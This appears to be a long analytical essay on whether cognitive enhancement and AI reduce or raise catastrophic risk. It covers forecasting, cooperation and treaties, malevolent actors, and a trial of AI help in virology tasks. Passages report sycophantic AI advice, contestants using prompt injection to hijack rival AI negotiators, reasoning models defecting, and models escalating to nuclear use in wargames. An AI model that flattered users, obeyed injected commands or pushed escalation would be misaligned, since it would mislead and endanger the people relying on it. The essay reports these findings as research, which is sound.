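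Torres also considers risks that people could understand but that science hasn't discovered yet, and sees them as a reason to speed up science. Suppose a dangerous experiment is six years away and the theory that would expose the danger is ten years away. It would be better to have the theory in five years, before the experiment. But enhancement might also bring the experiment forward to year three, and the theory would still come too late.

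Torres gives the historical example that scientists in the early twentieth century could not have known that burning fossil fuels changes the climate, but the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by five or six degrees. Scientists did not begin the continuous measurements that proved the gas was building up until 1958, six decades after his calculation.

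### What makes a good forecaster

Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence of how much thinking ability improves foresight. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock found political and economic experts' predictions barely better than chance, but later identified a group of "superforecasters" who were much more accurate. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that ordinary volunteers in the tournament scored higher on intelligence tests than about 70 percent of the population, and superforecasters higher than about 80 percent. A commitment to revising one's beliefs and improving predicted who became a superforecaster about three times as strongly as intelligence did. An hour of training improved accuracy by about 10 percent.

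Intelligence probably matters more than this comparison suggests. The volunteers were brighter than average, and any trait looks less important when the people being compared differ little in it. The tournament also provides no evidence about people far more intelligent than anyone alive today.

An AI assistant can also help people forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of work by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy by 24 to 28 percent. Schoenegger and colleagues, who ran the experiment, told one version of the assistant to reason like a superforecaster and another to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often similar events have happened before). Both versions helped more than an older chatbot that made no predictions. When the researchers excluded one unusual question, the superforecaster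 version improved accuracy by 41 percent and the overconfident version by 29 percent.

### AI forecasters against the best people

Specialised AI systems now roughly match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about politics, economics and current events. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a scale on which

score = 100 × (1 − √*B*)

Here *B* is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Harford reports scores of 68.9 for a typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning.

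The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, so the institute has to adjust statistically for differences in difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI models are competing against people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the criticism is fair. In April 2026 superforecasters still led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on questions taken from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. By July a system from Cassi AI had moved slightly ahead of them on these questions.

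Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. The points compare the logarithms of the probabilities each side gave to the actual outcome, so zero is a tie. The bots had trailed by 20 points in mid-2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

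Much of the AI systems' strength comes from research. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes how Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. Data sometimes seems scarce because too few people have time to read it, and AI can help with that.

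It is less clear that AI adds anything to what forecasters already know. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had convincingly beaten the market prices they were given. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI models, but finds that superforecasters added much more information in the one round of human forecasts available. Matching a market is useful when one exists, but there is no well-informed market on whether a new kind of laboratory experiment could start a pandemic.

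AI is also weaker at forecasting how a policy would change the chance of a disaster. Governments need such forecasts to judge remedies, but they are harder to make than forecasts of the disaster itself. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these conditional questions about a year earlier, and that experts still think top superforecasters are better at them. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead governments about a policy's effect. For example, countries that stockpile vaccines may have more epidemics because they face more danger, not because of the stockpiles. Researchers are now testing whether AI can tell causation from correlation in the strategy game Freeciv, where they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

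### Forecasting AI itself

Forecasters have predicted AI progress poorly, though many people consider AI the largest source of catastrophic risk. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

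| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
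| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts were more bullish than most, and he traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 the data didn't yet show whether a recent acceleration would last. He also misread the curve, on which a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. Better thinking could have corrected his reading of the curve, but he had to wait for more data to know whether the acceleration would last.

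Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have had little effect on employment or economic output by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where forecasters guessed 20 percentage points too low. This error matters because hacking is one of the abilities most relevant to catastrophe.

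### Hurricanes and disasters without precedent

Hurricane forecasting shows how much AI can improve prediction when feedback is plentiful. The US National Hurricane Center updates its forecast for each storm every six hours and learns within days how far off it was. Decades of these records give an AI model thousands of examples to learn from. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. An extra day of warning gives a city much more time to evacuate. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that through early September the model's five-day forecasts of storms' paths were up to 30 percent better than the center's official ones.

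Unprecedented catastrophes provide no such record. Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent and another puts it at 1 percent. Each year without a catastrophe favours the lower estimate by a factor of 0.999 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.009, so it would take about 330 such years to favour it by 20 to 1. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, this evidence may mislead, because survivors would see only catastrophe-free years whatever the risk. Analysts can learn something from near misses and smaller disasters, such as laboratory leaks that infect a few people, but they have to argue about how far the lessons apply to larger catastrophes.

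Success in forecasting ordinary questions may not carry over to more consequential ones. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million forecasting questions. Predictions generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### How better analysis can go wrong

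Able people can use their ability to defend what they already believe. Kahan and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, asked Americans to interpret a table of figures. People who were good with numbers did better when the table was about a skin cream. When the same figures were about gun control, they were more divided along party lines than people who were worse with numbers. Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success, but anyone whose salary depends on a technology being safe could plausibly reason in the same biased way.

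Analysts who rely on the same AI model may also make the same mistakes. If *n* forecasts each have a typical error of σ, and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *n*)

If individual forecasts are typically off by 10 percentage points, the average of 100 independent forecasts would be off by about 1 point. If the forecasts' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average would be off by about 7 points, and adding thousands more forecasts would barely help. Some builders of forecasting bots therefore combine models from different companies. Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent evidence that their AI assistant made people's forecasts too alike, but they studied single predictions, whereas a whole profession might consult one model for years. People can create the same problem without AI. Cremer and Kemp argue in *Democratising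 Risk* that a single approach dominates the study of existential risk, and call for a more varied group of analysts who state their assumptions openly.

AI advice can also mislead by pleasing the person who asks. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Users rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more. The experiments concerned personal conflicts, but a laboratory director who asks whether an experiment is safe enough might also get a flattering answer. Deliberate manipulation would be worse. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested AI models on nearly 77,000 people and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A company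 or government that controlled a trusted forecasting system could use it to steer decisions, and the system's past accuracy would make people less likely to check its forecasts.

Good analysis can be dangerous if it shows people how to cause harm. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Analysts can keep such findings within a small group, but then fewer people can spot their mistakes.

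### Whether smarter developers would see the danger

TsviBT argues that more intelligent AI developers would more readily see the danger in their own work. Most leaders of AI research don't want everyone to die, so he expects them to stop if they understand that AGI would kill them. He accepts that very intelligent people can deceive themselves, but thinks that understanding a danger makes it feel concrete, and therefore harder to deny. For example, people recoil from a needle that has just been in someone with HIV, even though they can't see the virus. He also expects social pressure to help, because developers who now dismiss critics as ignorant of AI would find that harder if the critics were plainly cleverer and better informed than the developers.

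The needle example is weaker than it seems. People fear the needle because doctors traced many infections to needles, and most people who recoil from it haven't worked out the danger for themselves. AGI has no such record, so developers would have to be convinced by theory, which leaves more room for self-deception.

Seeing the danger may also not be enough to make developers stop. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but their companies kept building more powerful systems. A developer can understand the risk and carry on because they believe a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. Benson-Tilsen's prediction also assumes that alignment is as hard as he thinks. If it is easier, smarter developers would be more likely to notice that and would have less reason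 to stop. His argument is most convincing for gifted young people who haven't yet chosen a career, because they have less to lose by concluding that the work is too dangerous.

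## Helping people and states cooperate

If an AI developer sees the danger but expects a careless rival to go ahead anyway, the developer has good reason to want an agreement with that rival. Cognitive enhancement could remove some, but not all, of the obstacles to such agreements.

### Why agreements fail

Political scientists have studied failed agreements mainly by asking why countries fight. War destroys lives and property, so two governments that knew how a war would end could both do better by agreeing to that outcome in advance. Suppose they dispute land worth 100 units, the stronger country has a 60 percent chance of winning, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. The stronger country can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war and the weaker one 40 − 10 = 30. Both would therefore do better with any peaceful split that gives the stronger country between 50 and 70.

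In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argued that sensible governments miss deals they would both prefer to war because they have private information, can't commit to keeping a promise, or are fighting over something they can't divide. Even when they can divide it, they may disagree about the shares. Some agreements are so complicated that nobody finds the version everyone would accept.

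Private information matters because governments know their own strength and have reason to exaggerate it. If the stronger country in the example puts its chance of winning at 80 percent and the weaker one thinks the odds are even, they expect 70 and 40 respectively from a war, so no split of 100 can satisfy both. Better analysis could narrow an honest disagreement, but it would not remove the incentive to bluff.

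Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that even perfectly rational bargainers can't fully escape this problem. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know only what an object is worth to themselves, and each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. Under the best possible voluntary procedure, the sale goes through only if the buyer values the object at least $25 more than the seller does, so 44 percent of worthwhile sales don't happen. More intelligence can't improve on that result, but it can sometimes help people check what the other side says.

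Better science has largely solved the problem of detecting nuclear tests, but that has not been enough to make every government accept a total ban. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where a test could look like an earthquake. The Americans had wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviets had offered three. Seismologists later became much better at telling explosions from earthquakes, and in 1996 negotiators completed a treaty banning all tests, backed by a worldwide network of sensors. It has still not come into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

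Better thinking does less to make commitments reliable. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. Cleverer Ukrainian negotiators might have foreseen the danger, but they could not have bound a future Russian government. A well-designed agreement helps a little, for example by having both sides make concessions in small steps so that neither risks much at once.

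Better thinking also doesn't settle disputes over how to divide something, because one side's gain is the other's loss. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Equal limits would let China catch up, while equal percentage cuts would keep it behind. If both sides become smarter, they may find something else to trade, but they may also just bargain harder.

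Among the obstacles to cooperation, better thinking most directly removes complexity. A treaty with 20 yes-or-no provisions has more than a million possible versions. In the 1970s, negotiators on the law of the sea were stuck over what companies should pay to mine the deep seabed. A computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped them compromise by showing how different fees would affect profits. The Reagan administration later refused to sign the treaty, largely because it objected to the rules on seabed mining.

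### When cooperation pays

The standard model of the commitment problem is a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries share a fishing ground, and each decides every year whether to keep to a quota. The table gives their yearly profits in millions of dollars.

| | B keeps to the quota | B overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the quota | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| A overfishes | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

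If they play only once, each country earns more by overfishing whatever the other does, so they end up with 1 each instead of 3. Repetition changes this because a cheat can lose future profits. Suppose each country keeps to the quota until the other cheats, and then overfishes for good. Let δ be the chance each year that the game continues for another year. Keeping to the quota is then worth 3 ÷ (1 − δ) in total, and cheating is worth 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ). Cooperation pays if

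δ ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5

The top of the fraction is the immediate gain from cheating, and the bottom is the difference between cheating successfully and mutual overfishing.

Slow detection makes cooperation harder. If a country can cheat for three years before the other notices, cooperation requires δ³ to be at least 0.5, so the yearly discount factor δ has to be at least 0.79. Better monitoring can therefore make an agreement workable even if neither country becomes more trustworthy.

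Even when the condition holds, cooperation isn't guaranteed. If each country expects the other to overfish, neither gains by holding back alone. Each country has to recognise that cooperation could benefit it, and then keep cooperating long enough for the other to notice.

### Do more intelligent people cooperate more?

In *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, the economist Garett Jones (2008) examined 36 earlier studies in which American students played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. He found that students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every 100-point rise in their college's average score on the SAT, an admissions test. In a summary quoted on Econlib, he said students at the best colleges cooperated about 15 percent more than typical students. Jones suggests that people with higher IQs are more patient and quicker to see what kind of game they are in.

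He compared colleges, which differ in wealth and culture as well as test scores. A few studies used the players' own scores. Segal and Hershberger (1999) had twins play 100 rounds against each other and found a correlation of 0.31 between a pair's average IQ and how often both cooperated.

An experiment by Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2018), in *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, is better evidence. They gave volunteers Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with abstract patterns, and sorted the volunteers into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups that were otherwise similar. According to *cooperative smarts* (2015), a blog post on an early version, the 130 participants did not know how the researchers had sorted them. Both kinds of group cooperated at similar rates at first. With practice, the higher-scoring groups reached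 almost full cooperation, while cooperation in the lower-scoring groups declined.

The gap disappeared when Proto and colleagues made each game likely to end sooner. In a later paper, they found that intelligence had a strong effect when players had to weigh a short-run gain against a long-run loss. Groups high in agreeableness or conscientiousness also cooperated more, but that effect faded. Intelligence seems to have helped people work out when restraint would benefit them and act accordingly, rather than making them more generous.

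In *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2022), the same three economists found that overall cooperation was higher when people of different ability played together than when they played separately. But the more intelligent players earned less and used harsher strategies in mixed groups, which the researchers attributed to less intelligent players making more mistakes in carrying out their strategies.

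In *Is intelligence at the root of cooperation?*, Collins quotes and disputes the view that intelligence helps people defect even more than it helps them cooperate, because cheating takes trickery. He cites Jones's results in response. But players in most of these experiments had little chance to lie or hide a move, so the results don't settle whether intelligence favours cooperation when deception is possible.

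### From students to states

Governments resemble the players in that they deal with each other for decades and can punish a broken promise by breaking one of their own. But an experimenter tells the players the payoffs and shows them every move, while governments argue about both. A president may also leave office before the benefits of restraint arrive, which has the same effect as a low δ.

Full compliance with a treaty also becomes less likely as more countries join. If each country has a 95 percent chance of complying in a given year, and they decide independently, two countries will both comply about 90 percent of the time, but 20 countries will all comply only about 36 percent of the time. One violation of a fishing treaty may do little harm, but one violation of a treaty on engineered diseases could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

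The experiments are least encouraging for the most dangerous cases. If a government believes that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a permanent advantage, it may expect a single betrayal to settle the contest. Greater intelligence did not help players cooperate when they expected little further interaction, so there is little reason to expect smarter leaders to trust each other here. They might do more good by recognizing the situation years in advance and changing the rules.

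### AI mediators and negotiators

AI can help people find an agreement even if it can't enforce one. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. People in small groups in Britain wrote down their views on a political question. A language model drafted many group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The system chose the statement with the broadest predicted support, then revised it after the participants criticised it.

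Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and afterwards the groups were less divided. The researchers used a language model that is now very old, so a current one would probably write better statements. But the participants were only stating opinions, and didn't have to give up money or territory or trust anyone else to do so.

Cities have since tried using AI with larger groups. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, voted on one another's ideas for the area's future, and software from Google's Jigsaw unit summarised the results. More than 2,000 ideas had the support of at least 80 percent of those who voted on them. AI helped people discover that they already agreed, which is useful when people assume they disagree.

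Negotiation also involves conflict. In 2025 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with each other more than 180,000 times. Warm agents reached more deals, while domineering ones were good at claiming a larger share. Some contestants used prompt injection, slipping commands into a message to take control of the other side's AI. Governments that let AI negotiate for them would have to guard against this kind of cheating, which doesn't work on human diplomats.

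### Do reasoning models cooperate?

Several experiments have found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, cooperate less than simpler models. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado gave each model 100 points to keep or put into a common pool, then doubled the pool and divided it equally among the group. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96 percent of the time, and its reasoning model o1 only 20 percent. David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), even though their models could pay to punish those who contributed too little.

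In a group of more than two, a player who contributes a point to such a pool gets back less than a point, so a selfish player who thinks it through will keep everything, at least if nobody can respond in a later round. GPT-4o may simply have been imitating generous people. These results fit the human experiments better than they first appear to. In both cases, better reasoning helps a player find the profitable move, and the rules determine whether that move is cooperative.

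Differences in reasoning don't fully explain why some models cooperate more than others. In 2025, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments with models from three companies. When a game was likely to end soon, Google's models mostly stopped cooperating, while OpenAI's kept cooperating and lost heavily to less generous opponents.

*CoopEval* (2026) found that recent models consistently defected in one-off dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned first. Of the changes to the game that it tested, binding contracts and a mediator that could act for both sides increased cooperation most. Repeating the game worked much less well when the models kept changing partners. This suggests that capable AI systems could cooperate if people gave them ways to commit themselves.

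Software could in principle make commitments that people can't. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz considered programs that can read each other's code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can't be exploited, even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. But nobody can yet read a neural network well enough to know what it will do, and its owner could show a rival one model and then run another.

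International crises are a harder test of whether AI can help states cooperate. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had three recent AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never chose to give way, and threats led to escalation more often than to concessions. The models may have treated the crises as fiction, so the experiment is weak evidence about what they would do with real weapons, but it is still a reason not to assume that an AI adviser will favour compromise.

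### Collective intelligence as general protection

Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, prefer to study cooperation by asking how well a group combines information that its members hold separately. They argue that treating every failure to cooperate as a prisoner's dilemma is too narrow. That framing usually assumes a few kinds of player and fixed rules, and it draws attention to avoiding bad outcomes rather than to what groups can do better than individuals.

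A society that shares information well could respond better to a pandemic, a crop failure or an AI accident without having predicted which would come. Yang and Sandberg compare this ability to a tightrope walker's pole, which helps prevent a fall whether the cause is a gust of wind, a wobble or something else. In 2009 the American defence research agency DARPA offered a prize for finding ten weather balloons placed around the United States. The winning team found them all in under nine hours by paying people who found balloons and those who had recruited the finders. A similar method might help trace carriers of a new disease.

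How to build this ability is less certain. Experiments with small groups have found that some groups do better than others across many kinds of tasks, and that one factor explains 43 percent of the variation in performance. Yang and Sandberg report a consensus that how members interact matters more than how skilled they are. Groups do better when people take turns speaking and are good at reading social cues. If interaction does matter more than skill, a government might reduce risk more by changing how its committees work than by making their members more intelligent.

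The consensus on what makes groups perform well is weaker than Yang and Sandberg suggest. In *Smart groups of smart people* (2017), Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested 312 people and found that members' IQs explained about 80 percent of the differences in group performance, with no benefit from taking turns. A larger analysis of 1,356 groups by Christoph Riedl and colleagues (2021) supports the importance of interaction, so IQ and interaction probably both matter. As Yang and Sandberg acknowledge, most such research covers routine tasks, and the same methods may not work in an emergency that affects millions.

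They also hope that conflicting goals can become a source of strength, as when a school of fish senses more of the sea than any one fish can. The comparison works better for information than for goals, because fish that swim in different directions mostly want the same things, food and safety. If China and the United States combined what they know about nuclear weapons, they would still have to decide how many each should have.

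### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies as initial signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

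Signatories to the declaration promise to work on common testing methods, publish findings that aren't sensitive, share warnings of serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Developers promise to build ways to shut down their own models, but they agree to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements. The declaration sets no shared limit on how dangerous a model may be.

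Seven weeks earlier, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing and perhaps an international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Since stronger proposals were already available, a lack of willingness is the more likely explanation for the weak terms. The American position also supports this explanation. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reports that President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

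In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still calls it AI.

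In November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work, and there are too few ideas about how it could. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a computer's choice.

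TsviBT thinks that what's still most lacking is ideas. He points out that nobody knows how to persuade almost everyone not to build AGI for a century, and he expects a more intelligent and prosperous society to be better at working out treaties. His argument is strongest for verification. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six ways for countries to check each other's large AI projects, including security features in chips, monitoring devices in data centres and protection for whistleblowers. Much of the equipment does not exist yet, and nobody has tested any of it against a government determined to cheat.

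Better inspection technology could also make some governments more willing to sign an agreement. A government that wants restraint but fears that its rivals will cheat may refuse to sign until it can check on them. One that expects to win, or doesn't believe in the danger, would have less reason to sign however good the inspections were.

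## Stronger malevolent and reckless actors

Cognitive enhancement would also make people more capable when agreements do not restrain them. Agreements restrain only people who want something from the other side. A cult that hopes to end the world has no reason to sign one, and a researcher who is sure an experiment is safe may see no need for one.

Three kinds of people might cause a catastrophe. Some individuals and small groups want to kill as many people as they can. Some leaders seek power without limit and will kill anyone in their way. Many more people mean well but take risks that endanger everyone, such as a scientist who makes a virus more infectious to study it. A would-be mass killer usually lacks skill, whereas a would-be dictator is more likely to lack loyal helpers. Well-meaning people may have plenty of both and cause harm by misjudging the danger.

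### The arithmetic of capable people

Suppose *N* people could each cause a disaster, and each independently tries with probability *p* in a given year. The chance that at least one of them tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is one in 1,000, the chance rises quickly with the number of people.

| People able to cause the disaster | Chance that someone tries within a year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
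| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

This arithmetic underlies Persson and Savulescu's worry that mass killing requires ever fewer people. Attempts can also fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, then *p* × *s* replaces *p* in calculating the chance of a disaster. Enhancement could raise the risk by increasing *N* or *s*, or lower it by making people less inclined to try.

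A modest rise in average ability greatly increases the number of people far above the old average. The next table shows the effect of an enhancement that raises everyone's IQ by 15 points (one standard deviation), assuming a world population of 8 billion whose abilities follow a bell curve.

| Ability needed, measured from the old average | People before | People after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
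| 4 standard deviations (IQ 160) | 253,000 | 10.8 million | 43 times |
| 5 standard deviations (IQ 175) | 2,300 | 253,000 | 110 times |

These numbers give some support to the claim that enhancement favours defenders. If inventing a new weapon takes an IQ of 160 and inventing a defence against it takes 175, there are 110 potential attackers for every potential defender before the enhancement and 43 afterwards. If defence takes less ability than attack, enhancement raises the number of potential attackers per potential defender.

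But the harm depends on how many attacks succeed, which the ratio alone doesn't determine. Suppose one in 10 million of the people able to build the weapon tries to use it each year. Growth in the number of people able to build it then raises the annual chance of at least one attempt from 2.5 percent to 66 percent. To keep the expected number of successful attacks the same, defenders would have to stop about 98 percent of the attacks that would previously have succeeded.

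Defenders might keep up with smarter attackers, because they can share their ideas openly and one good vaccine can protect billions of people, while attackers have to work in secret. However, defenders have to guard every target, since an attacker needs only one that is unguarded. It also takes time to turn a good idea into a working defence. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators authorised it only in December. Some of the delay in such cases comes from official timetables. Forethought points out that a key regulatory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the companies announced their trial results.

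The example is exaggerated in several ways. No existing method could raise everyone's IQ by 15 points, and a rise of 5 points would have a far smaller effect. Nobody knows whether IQ still follows a bell curve so far from the average. Most people with an IQ of 160 never study microbiology, and a less gifted person with training and patience may be more dangerous than someone with a higher IQ who lacks that training.

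AI can make one particular task easier without raising everyone's general ability. If an AI lowered the ability needed for an attack from four standard deviations above the mean to three, the number of potential attackers would rise about 43-fold, but the number of people able to invent a defence would not change.

### Intelligence, violence and malevolence

All this assumes that people remain equally willing to attack as they become more able. More intelligent people commit less violent crime on average. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) found that, among about 700,000 Swedish men, those with lower scores on the army's conscription tests were more likely to have been convicted of a violent crime. Clever offenders may avoid conviction more often, which would exaggerate the difference. Most violent crime is also impulsive, so it provides little evidence about people who would spend years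 preparing an attack.

Willingness to commit violence would have to fall by a factor of 43 to offset the increase in the number of people with IQs above 160. No known relationship between intelligence and violence is nearly that steep.

O'Boyle and colleagues (2013) pooled 48 samples and found no consistent link between intelligence and the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). If that is also true at the extremes, raising everyone's intelligence would increase the number of brilliant malevolent people by the same proportion as the number of brilliant kind people. But such samples include few exceptionally intelligent people, and malevolent people may lie on questionnaires.

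Technical ability doesn't seem to protect people from extremism either. In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), the sociologists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that engineers were heavily overrepresented among violent Islamists. They suggest that poor job prospects and a preference for order and certainty contributed.

### What has held mass killers back

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a leader who expected the end of the world. In 1993 its members spread anthrax bacteria over part of Tokyo, but they had grown a harmless strain and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Their nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands, far fewer deaths than the cult wanted. Richard Danzig and colleagues (2011), who interviewed former members, concluded that the cult's biological work suffered because its members lacked tacit knowledge,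 the practical skill that people learn by doing rather than reading. They warned against taking comfort from the failures and compared the risk from such groups to Russian roulette.

In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines for the army, although a review by the National Academies found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove this. If the FBI was right, one expert with access to a good laboratory did more harm with biological weapons than a wealthy cult did.

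Very few people have had both the desire to kill at random and the skill and materials to do so on a large scale. Many terrorists also want political concessions or public sympathy, which they would lose through mass killing. Enhancement would mainly make the skill more common. Attackers would still have to obtain materials, keep their plans secret and avoid the police, though cleverer people might be better at all of these.

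### Trials of AI help in biology

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much a tool or enhancement, such as AI, improves someone's ability to do a task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of uplift from AI, held in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks that resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

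Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that chance could easily explain. On the task of keeping cells alive in a dish, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made success somewhat less likely.

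So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and a panel of experts and superforecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The trial also offers a little evidence about human ability. Among participants without AI, those who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed with the cells. The pattern was similar but less certain in the AI group, and AI did not help high scorers noticeably more than low scorers. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it.

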